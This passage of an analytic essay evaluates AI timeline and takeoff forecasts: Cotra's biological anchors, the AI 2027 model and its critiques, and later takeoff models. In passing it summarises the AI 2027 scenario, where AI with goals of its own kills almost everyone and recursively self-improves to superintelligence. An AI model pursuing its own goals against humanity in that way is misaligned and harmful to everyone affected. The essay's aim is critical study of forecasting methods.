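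His own 50 per cent for 2060 includes a further adjustment. He explained that being mildly surprised if something fails to happen would normally mean a probability of 60 or 65 per cent, but he lowered his figure because he thought the burden of proof lay with people who expect transformative AI. That may be good practice for a cautious forecaster, but it means his numbers combine what the model implies with his view about the burden of proof.

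### Is the brain a bound at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities.) The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, one with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs $10^{13}$ operations per second and expected human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not appear.

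According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky thought that comparing the brain's computations with an artificial system's was no better, because the artificial system will use them very differently and might need fewer or more.

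His imaginary opponents then ask whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper limit on the computation required. He answers that such a limit assumes the method can work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level.

Yudkowsky had his opponents point out that if the anchors are uninformative, he can't use them to conclude that Cotra's dates are too late. He conceded this and explained that the method gives very little information about the date, and that he expected AGI sooner for other reasons.

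Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of Yudkowsky's attack missed the bounding argument. Cotra had argued that once one route becomes affordable, somebody will probably take it or a cheaper one, and she hadn't assumed that people would keep using the methods of 2020. The argument therefore requires only that something close to existing methods would work if people spent enough on it. Yudkowsky had called this premise tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky called it "tentative and probably true". Karnofsky also conceded that the report gave people who expected AI earlier on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

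That narrows the dispute to one factual question, and the evidence since then favours Karnofsky. Alexander finds in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that performance has mostly kept rising predictably with computation, and that no new approach has replaced deep learning. The closest thing to a break came around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation for each answer. Moravec's failure is still a useful warning, because it shows that the date when computers matched the brain's speed was not an upper limit on when AI would arrive while people lacked a way to train large networks.

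Yudkowsky also made a more specific objection that has held up well. At the rate Cotra assumed, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. He doubted that anyone could reproduce 2021's AI with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power, because nobody in 2006 knew how to train networks with many layers. If he was right, Cotra's rate was far too low.

### One bad number

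Alexander's 2026 article traces the model's error mainly to that rate. Cotra had expected better algorithms to add about 30 per cent a year to what each FLOP could achieve, but the measured figure for 2020 to 2025 was about 200 per cent. Alexander writes that she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in total, and it grew 10.7-fold. The 10.7-fold figure is roughly the product of 3.6-fold growth in computation and threefold growth in efficiency.

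If effective compute multiplies by $g$ each year, it takes $n/\log_{10} g$ years to cross a gap of $n$ orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra's gap was about twelve orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's $10^{23}$ FLOP to around $10^{35}$.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's rates for the years after 2025) | 30 | 2050 |
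| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for what she expected) | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold (the same, with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 12 | 2032 |

The first row comes from multiplying the three rates in Cotra's report. It fits her median much better than the second, so Alexander's 3.6 may make the report look somewhat better than it should. Either way, correcting the one rate removes most of the error and matters more than the choice of anchor, even though the anchors look like the most uncertain part of the model. The lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, but at the measured rate effective compute would grow by that much in about 13 years.

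Cotra had little evidence for the number. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or a gain of about 68 per cent a year. She chose a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative system than on a narrow, well-defined test. Even without this adjustment, the figure would have been much too low. Later research found that the apparent rate can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

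A sensitivity analysis might have caught this, and Cotra gave readers a spreadsheet to try one. In his 2022 review, Alexander changed several inputs together. He made algorithms improve faster, which moved the date earlier, but he also made chips improve more slowly and cut the spending limit to a tenth, which moved it later. The median went from 2052 to about 2065. Because the changes partly offset each other, this small net shift shows little about the effect of any one of them, though Alexander concluded that they didn't do much. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, identified a related fault in the model. It treated important rates as single fixed values, which made its range of dates too narrow.

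### What people expected in late 2026

When Alexander wrote in February 2026, most people in the debate expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later dates came mainly from people who thought current methods would fail. In 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

Estimates from November 2026 span much the same years. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he said he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He saw about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029.

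These forecasts are of different events. Cotra counts AI as transformative only if it raises world economic growth from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30 per cent. A person could agree with Patel about 2030 and still doubt that factories and power stations would grow that fast by 2036.

Nobody can simply extend the recent rates either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, a leading AI company, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Cotra had assumed that spending on a single training run would grow 1.4-fold a year after 2025. But at a fourfold rate, Anthropic's annual spending on computing would pass 1 per cent of American GDP, roughly $300 billion, in about a year and a half. Growth will probably have to slow soon after that unless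 AI is earning enormous sums by then.

### Which bounds held up?

Transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, hasn't arrived, so nobody knows the right date. We can still ask whether good arguments now support the opinions that Karnofsky's ranges excluded.

The lower limits look sound. A chance below 10 per cent for 2036 or below 25 per cent for 2060 would be hard to defend without arguing that present methods are about to stop working. The limits were also worth stating because they excluded views that people held. Many people in 2021 thought that AI of this kind was far off. A rival model by Tom Davidson, which Epoch AI had rated the best of its type, relied on general base rates instead of computation. It gave only about 8 per cent for 2036, 13 per cent for 2060 and 20 per cent for 2100, all below Karnofsky's limits.

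The 50 per cent ceiling for 2036 no longer marks the limit of what a reasonable person can believe. Karnofsky wrote that he would have a hard time understanding anyone who went above it, but such views are now easy to understand. A later model by Davidson builds on Cotra's and adds AI that speeds up its own development. When an analyst put the measured growth rates into it, the result was AGI in 2030, which is outside even the range between Cotra's aggressive and conservative medians, 2040 and 2090. Some informed people, including Erdil, still hold views that fit under the ceiling. The 75 per cent ceiling for 2060 has a similar problem, since anyone who is fairly sure of AGI by the 2040s will be above it.

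The floors held because underestimating algorithmic progress only made them safer. They rested on a method of building AI that was supposed to be wasteful, and faster progress reduced the computation it needed. To justify the ceiling for 2036, someone had to show that there would be too little computation by then even with the fastest plausible growth. Cotra's rates were best guesses, and the one she chose for algorithms was slow.

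Starting from GPT-3, growth of 3.6-fold a year would bring effective compute to about $10^{32}$ FLOP by 2036, which is enough for the short-horizon anchor but a hundred thousand times too little for the long-horizon one. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would bring it to about $10^{39}$ FLOP, more than every anchor except evolution requires. Even if growth slows well before then, a shortage of compute no longer gives much reason to keep the probability below a half.

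## What did the AI 2027 timelines model do besides give dates?

Cotra extrapolated the amount of computation that people could afford and used it as a stand-in for what AI could do. By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate AI's abilities more directly. In April of that year a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about the arrival of superhuman AI, together with a model of when AI could take over the programming at a leading AI company. The dates got most of the attention, but the authors and their defenders have given several reasons for building the model besides predicting dates.

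### A story with a date in its name

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its coding in early 2027. China steals a copy of the company's AI. By the end of the year, AI that improves itself has become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every mental task. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on, and AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and just manages to make its AI safe.

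Eli Lifland, who worked on both the story and the model, described the group's aims in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast. They thought nobody had worked through in detail how such events might unfold. They wanted a concrete scenario to give critics something to disagree with, help people who found it convincing decide what to work on, and reach readers who would never finish an abstract argument. The group tried to make the story as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and expected many of the details to be wrong.

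None of these aims requires 2027 to be the right year, and the year didn't come from the model anyway. When the group began writing in early 2024, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave superhuman AI an even chance of arriving by 2027. Lifland worked on the timelines forecast near the end, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. He told AXRP that the forecast influenced the story a little but mainly explained the group's reasoning.

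### Extending a trend in task length

The model uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In early 2025 the best public AI system had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent, meaning it completed about four in five coding tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three and a half months since 2024, although the faster rate rested on few data points.

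Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, asked when this trend would produce a *superhuman coder*. They meant an AI that can do all the coding a company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer. Their simpler method starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and doubles it until it passes a threshold. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9.

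Jurkovic set the threshold at a month and a half of working time. Lifland chose ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people whose completion times it measured weren't the best experts. The method then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI starts to help with research. A Monte Carlo simulation combines these steps, using ranges for most of the numbers.

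The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for each remaining difficulty, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch also put their own numbers into this method.

| Median year for a superhuman coder (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
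|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

### A curve that reaches infinity

Most of the argument about the model concerns one assumption. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance, and Jurkovic 40 per cent, that growth would be *superexponential*, which in their model means that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes $T_0$, then $n$ doublings take

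$$t_n = T_0\left(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}\right) = \frac{T_0\,(1 - 0.9^n)}{0.1}$$

As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so all the doublings together, however many there are, take $T_0/0.1$. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that is 45 months. Solving for $n$ gives the horizon $H$ after $t$ months, from a starting value of $H_0$:

$$H = H_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

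The exponent is $\ln 2/\ln 0.9$. The table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Months after March 2025 | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
| 42 | 160 hours | 6,800 years |
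| 45 | 260 hours | Infinite |

The formula for the 45 months contains neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, so that the AI began with tasks 60 billion times shorter. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

The arithmetic shows why so little changed. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 extra doublings.

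| Starting horizon | Doublings to reach ten years | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting with a nanosecond horizon adds more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but eight months on the other curve. On that other curve, the nanosecond AI takes 44 months to reach a 15-minute horizon. By then its horizon is doubling about every three days, so it goes from 15 minutes to ten years in less than another month.

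The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that this showed something was wrong, since nobody would give an AI limited to nanosecond-long tasks a 5.8 per cent chance of becoming a superhuman coder within the year. But he thought the fault didn't matter for a model that always starts with an AI that can do 15-minute tasks. Growth is supposed to become superexponential only once AI can do tasks of a certain length, so a user who lowers the starting length should also lower the chance of superexponential growth. Lifland made the same point.

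The test also shows that the date depends far more on the 10 per cent by which each doubling time shrinks than on Lifland's threshold. Raising the threshold from ten years to 1,200 adds only about four months on this curve. But the horizon takes 51 months to reach ten years if the shrinkage is 5 per cent, and 28 months if it is 15 per cent. The April model included no uncertainty about this number, although Lifland told AXRP that they had picked it because it seemed roughly reasonable.

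Lifland had reasons to expect some acceleration. Moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, but someone who can manage a 100-year project probably needs few more to manage a 500-year one. He also expects AI eventually to beat the best people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. These are decent reasons to think the curve bends upwards at some point, but they don't show that it had started to by 2025.

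### Six curves through the same data

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique that took the Reddit test as a starting point. One objection was that the curve implies changes nobody can explain. Near the end, the horizon rises from 1,000 years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Companies couldn't train a new model or build many more chips in that time, and AI's help with research can't explain the rise because the model counts it separately.

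titotal also ran the model backwards. Its formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated a gain of 3 to 30 per cent. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a mistake in this formula. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders exist. Halfway there, the model should have used 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The mistake had moved Lifland's median about nine months too early. The intended formula can't fall below 1, even when someone runs it into the past, so titotal had found a symptom of the mistake.

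Other objections concerned the model's presentation. The write-up fits a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the code never uses it and instead relies on a range of dates that each forecaster entered by hand. The runs labelled exponential also accelerate, because they include AI's help with research. A graph that members of the group had shared as their prediction didn't come from the model. Lifland accepted these last two points and apologised for the graph. He agreed that the write-up was unclear about RE-Bench, but defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement.

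To show how little the data settle, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's measurements, if one accepts a plausible-sounding reason for ignoring some of them:

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve, with Jurkovic's middle values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
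| The faster trend of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, at a rate fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of about ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them and didn't consider them equally likely. Read as exploratory modelling in Bankes's sense, they show that the date doesn't survive a change of assumptions. titotal concluded that people should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty and avoid any that would blow up in their faces if the forecast turned out badly wrong.

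### Why publish a model this uncertain?

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in the model, but still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They said they had published the model so that readers could see where the dates came from and other people could improve on it, and because it was the "least bad" timelines model available. They challenged critics to produce a better one.

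A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that nobody should judge a model by how it compares with other models, and that if the authors choose the shape of the function and then set its sensitive parameters by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Another critic added that a bad model can be worse than none, citing a 2010 economics paper on government debt that politicians used to justify spending cuts before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. These critics are right by the standard of adequacy for purpose, because even the best available model may be too poor for its intended use.

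Lifland also said that the model had changed its authors' minds, and the changes in their forecasts support this. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because he found the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convincing. Lifland moved his median earlier, from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. So the model influenced the authors' opinions and didn't just illustrate them. But changing someone's mind is only a merit if the change is justified, and in July 2025 Lifland moved his median back to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

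Another LessWrong commenter suggested that the model had a more modest purpose, which was to check that the scenarios didn't conflict with existing trends. In the commenter's account, the authors started with general arguments that AI might soon matter enormously, then wrote concrete scenarios and checked them against the model. The commenter thought that nobody should expect a simple extrapolation to produce a whole view of the future, and that METR's trend can't do so either without many further assumptions about what AI research involves.

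This fits Lifland's account of how the group worked. But a consistency check is only useful if a scenario can fail it. The first LessWrong commenter pointed out that a modeller with so many parameters to choose by hand can find a trend to match almost any story. The model could perhaps have ruled out a superhuman coder in the summer of 2025, but it couldn't distinguish 2027 from 2032, which was the date it gave with FutureSearch's numbers.

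### What has happened since

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was still forecasting an *automated coder*, a weaker milestone than a superhuman coder, so titotal's two fastest curves look wrong. The model's own medians are harder to score, because a median of 2027 with a range up to 2039 is compatible with almost any outcome so far.

The story made more specific claims about 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written that autumn, found that the story's predictions for the middle of the year had largely come true, with progress about a month behind. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was roughly 65 per cent of the story's pace. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. If the whole schedule stretched in proportion, the superhuman coder that the story places in March 2027 would arrive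 about a year late at 65 per cent, and between two and ten months late at the newer rates.

The AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. It explained that when it made its estimate, METR hadn't yet published its study of programmers who worked more slowly with AI tools. The group thought that by late 2025 the speed-up had reached about the level it had assumed for the start of the year. AI companies' revenue, however, was higher than the scenario had projected, as one of the forecasters pointed out in a discussion at Second Thoughts.

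This is a respectable record for a forecast about an unprecedented technology, but it mostly tests the story, and only the part before AI takes over its own development. World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, also matched the data well in the years before its predicted turning point.

The measured horizons test the disputed curve more directly. In the AXRP interview, recorded several months before its release, Lifland and his host put the latest horizon, at a 50 per cent success rate, at 14 hours and recalled one of perhaps two hours a year earlier. That suggests a sevenfold rise, compared with 3.3-fold on METR's long-run trend, 6.3-fold on the exponential curve and 7.7-fold on the superexponential curve. So Lifland and Jurkovic were right to favour the recent rate over the long-run one, but the first year's data can't show whether growth is exponential or superexponential. A second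 year's data should, because the two curves differ almost fourfold by then. However, as Lifland acknowledged, METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the best models well.

### Showing that it could be soon

Lifland and Kokotajlo mainly defended the model by arguing that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They were claiming that nobody could rule this out, which is like giving a how-possibly explanation of an event that hasn't happened yet. The claim was worth making because many people thought they could rule it out, and it survives titotal's critique. Even without a superexponential curve, if horizons double every two and a half months, the fast end of the model's range, a 15-minute horizon grows to a month and a half after ten doublings, in April 2027. Lifland said that even someone sure there was no such curve should give 2027 more than a 10 per cent chance, if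 they accepted the rest of the model.

But if one line of arithmetic shows that 2027 is possible, the larger model adds little to that result. It was supposed to estimate how likely 2027 was, and that estimate depends on hand-picked numbers. In June 2025, after the first corrections, Lifland's two methods still gave a chance of about 25 to 40 per cent by the end of 2027. Someone who doubts the superexponential curve has no reason to accept that range.

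### Reasoning that other people can check

The model was most useful for making its authors' reasoning visible. They published their parameters and code, so a Reddit user could find a failure in the model and a physicist could trace its cause. In May 2025, after suggestions from Peter Johnson, Lifland changed how the model handled diminishing returns to research, along with several smaller things. His medians moved later by 18 months with one method and 15 months with the other. Readers could not have made such corrections if they had been told only that AI would probably arrive around 2028.

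The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that such work needs traditional peer review. Zvi answered that the episode was itself the review, and that it had worked. It did work, but only because *AI 2027* kept spreading, which led titotal to look at the code after planning to ignore the model. A less popular model with the same mistakes might never have had a careful reader.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast also had no notice until December 2025 that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Lifland had earlier hesitated to add one because he feared that many readers would then dismiss a model he considered informative, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. But a modeller who publishes a model to show readers where its dates come from has to tell them about the reliance on judgement, even if they might react badly to it.

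Splitting the forecast into steps also shows where people disagree. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland's median estimates for the steps after RE-Bench add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. (Medians don't strictly add, so this is a rough comparison.) The two nearly agreed on how long AI would take to learn to handle several projects at once. The largest difference was over how long it would take to learn to work without automatic feedback, for which Lifland allowed 6 months and FutureSearch 18. FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts did. Researchers can investigate this by removing the scores and measuring how much worse the agents do. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives the FutureSearch forecasters' reasons for adding another year to the model's date, including that governments might intervene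 or leading companies might stumble.

Other people have built on the work less than hoped. Lifland told AXRP he was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios or other follow-ups had appeared, given how much attention *AI 2027* received. The main successor, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, came from the same group.

### Acting on a flawed model

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, by the authors' count. The authors spoke at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, and a video about the story drew millions of views. Few of these people can have read the model's code, so for most of them the model mattered because it existed. Lifland acknowledged that some people, including Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the story to make it more engaging, sometimes cited the length of the supporting research as a reason to take the story seriously.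 He thought this was mostly fair but could be misread.

titotal objected most strongly to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". An essay in reply accepted the technical criticisms but defended acting on the forecast anyway. Carrying on as normal is also a bet, it argued, and usually rests on a model that nobody has written down, which was Epstein's argument for explicit models. It considered a few years of lower savings, or a delay in having children, a fair hedge against a real chance of enormous change. For people who work on AI policy, the essay doubted that plans robust to every timeline exist. Someone who expects AGI in a few years should perhaps join a state government now, while someone who expects it in thirty should build up expertise first.

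The essay is right that nobody can avoid choosing, but its argument requires only a fair chance that AI will transform society within a few decades. There were already grounds for believing that without this model, such as Cotra's work. A decision that makes sense if superhuman coders arrive by 2028 but not if they arrive in 2035 does depend on the model, and the model can't support it. Some hedges also carry more risk than the essay suggests, because some people who put off having children for several years will no longer be able to have them.

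Governments could make more dangerous mistakes. Another commenter worried that politicians would use forecasts like this one to justify a harder line against China, and thought a war between great powers was more likely in the next decade than an AI takeover.

### The most likely year and the median

The most common misunderstanding was about the year in the title. The most likely single year for an event, the *mode*, can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance, more than any other year, but gives the years after 2030 a combined 60 per cent. Then 2027 is the mode, although the forecaster thinks the event will probably happen after 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast was lopsided in this way. When Lifland corrected the benchmarks-and-gaps method in May 2025, its median moved from December 2028 to March 2030, but 2027 remained one of its two most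 likely years.

After the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back his date for the end of humanity. In January 2026 the group published a clarification that named articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some of them had implied that the group was once confident about 2027. They had also exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year from the old forecast with a figure from the new model that was closer to a median. They attributed that figure to Kokotajlo although, as stated on the website, it was based on Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

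The journalists made errors, but the authors had made those errors easy to make by putting the most likely year in the title and, as they admitted, not reporting their old medians very prominently. Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to people's fixation on the date more than the group had anticipated. He also thinks that many readers correctly learned that AI could arrive quickly. If so, the story partly succeeded as communication, though any readers who came away with a firm date misunderstood what its authors believed.

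The newspapers' version was soon out of date too. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

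## Do models of AI takeoff reveal new dynamics and guide measurement?

The *AI 2027* timelines model stops once AI can do all of a company's coding. How fast AI improves after that depends on a feedback loop in which better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI. People who model this loop call the period of rapid improvement a *takeoff*. Their models seem well suited to showing a system's core dynamics and guiding data collection, two of the purposes on Epstein's list.

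### Faster research and harder ideas

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, which slows the loop because each further improvement takes more work. Simple arithmetic shows what determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company, and the company's stock of chips stays the same. The AI takes a time $T_1$ to make its own research twice as fast. Doubling the speed again takes $h$ times as much work, because the easier ideas are gone, but the AI now works twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

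$$T_2 = \frac{h}{2}\,T_1 = b\,T_1$$

If $h$ stays the same, every doubling takes $b$ times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter ($b < 1$) if each needs less than twice as much work as the last ($h < 2$), and longer ($b > 1$) if each needs more than twice as much. Unless ideas become easier to find, $b$ can't be less than a half.

Adding up the first $n$ doublings gives

$$t_n = T_1\,\frac{1 - b^n}{1 - b}$$

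When $b$ is below 1, $b^n$ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, $T_1/(1-b)$. If the first doubling takes one year and $b = 0.7$, that time is three years and four months. The superexponential curve for time horizons reached infinity in the same way.

| Research speed, compared with the start | Years if $b = 0.7$ | Years if $b = 1$ | Years if $b = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
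| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times | 2.2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 32 times | 2.8 | 5 | 7.4 |
| About 1,000 times | 3.2 | 10 | 26 |
| About 1,000,000 times | 3.3 | 20 | 187 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | Never | Never |

The tenth doubling takes about 15 days if $b$ is 0.7 and more than five years if it is 1.2. Real research can't become infinitely fast, so the bottom row only means that progress accelerates until something the formula leaves out stops it. Progress slows if $b$ is 1.2, but it doesn't stop.

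The threshold also doesn't determine how fast a takeoff will be, because all the times in the table scale with the length of the first doubling. If that doubling takes a month, research becomes a thousand times faster in 26 months even with $b = 1.2$, but if it takes ten years, the same gain takes 32 years with $b = 0.7$.

### Three models with different purposes

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, from the report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, was meant to estimate how quickly AI would go from doing 20 per cent of mental tasks to doing all of them. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it uses the brain, as Cotra's model does, to estimate how much effective compute (computation multiplied by gains in algorithms) AGI would need. But it also splits AI research into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. A formula from growth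 economics, in which ideas get harder to find, then calculates how much software improves from the automated work and the computing power for experiments. Better software raises effective compute again. With Davidson's settings, the model had AGI arriving in 2040.

Epoch AI's GATE (2025) uses a similar core to simulate how automation by AI would affect investment and economic growth in different scenarios. With its median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. According to AI Futures Project, neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that their model is meant to be a good representation of what happens once AI does all AI research. Anyone who cites GATE on the speed of an intelligence explosion is therefore using it for a purpose Epoch AI didn't claim.

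The AI Futures Model of December 2025 is meant to represent that period. Its main output is how well AI can automate and speed up research on AI software. The group also gave reasons for building it that don't depend on the forecasts being right. A model lets the group weigh its arguments openly instead of in its members' heads, lets readers see which arguments matter most, and makes it easier to take new data into account. The group said only some of the settings rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

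The model has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI can replace a company's whole coding staff. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and for the help that AI already gives researchers.
2. **Automating research taste.** *Research taste* is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher and which makes human researchers unnecessary.
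3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI continues to improve itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Some simulated takeoffs reach superintelligence within months. Others fizzle out until the company gets more computing power.

In the last stage, better coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The fastest takeoffs therefore usually come from improvements in taste, which get more out of each experiment. The group calculates $b$ for taste alone, with coding and computing power held fixed:

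$$b = 2^{\,d/q \,-\, 1}$$

Here $d$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $q$ measures how quickly better taste raises the value of research. Their median values are 0.315 and 0.248, so $b$ is about 1.2, and better taste alone would not produce an explosion. But $b$ is below 1 in 38 per cent of the simulations, and below 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* takeoff model, in 17 per cent.

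These percentages depend on the ranges the group entered. In the median case, raising $q$ by only 27 per cent would bring $b$ down to the threshold of 1. The group estimated part of $q$ from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures, which may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will learn to choose experiments.

### A five-year shift with little new evidence

The new model gave later dates for full coding automation than the *AI 2027* model did, by about three to five years. With median settings, the old model's superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 and the new model's arrives in December 2031. AI Futures Project traced the difference to four changes:

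| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as people | 1 year |
| New values for other settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The group wrote that these improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. Part of the largest change came from an assumption the group hadn't noticed making. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. But if ideas get harder to find, faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, and progress drifts back towards its old rate. Although the group had never stated the assumption, writing down the model made it possible to find and correct the mistake, which is a good example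 of what Epstein values in explicit models.

If people can move a forecast by several years mainly by rebuilding the model, another rebuild may move it again, which is a reason not to rely on the dates. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* introduced a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. It criticised the larger model for being too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. Changing one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

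Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't treat their model's output as their final forecast either. Lifland moved his median for coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. But he adjusted towards a faster takeoff. He raised the model's 43 per cent chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder to 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips or automates the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept the model's median date but widened the range around it. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular settings.

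Those adjustments are sensible and visible to readers, but they mean that Lifland's 60 per cent depends heavily on his judgement about things the model doesn't contain.

### Is the threshold a discovery?

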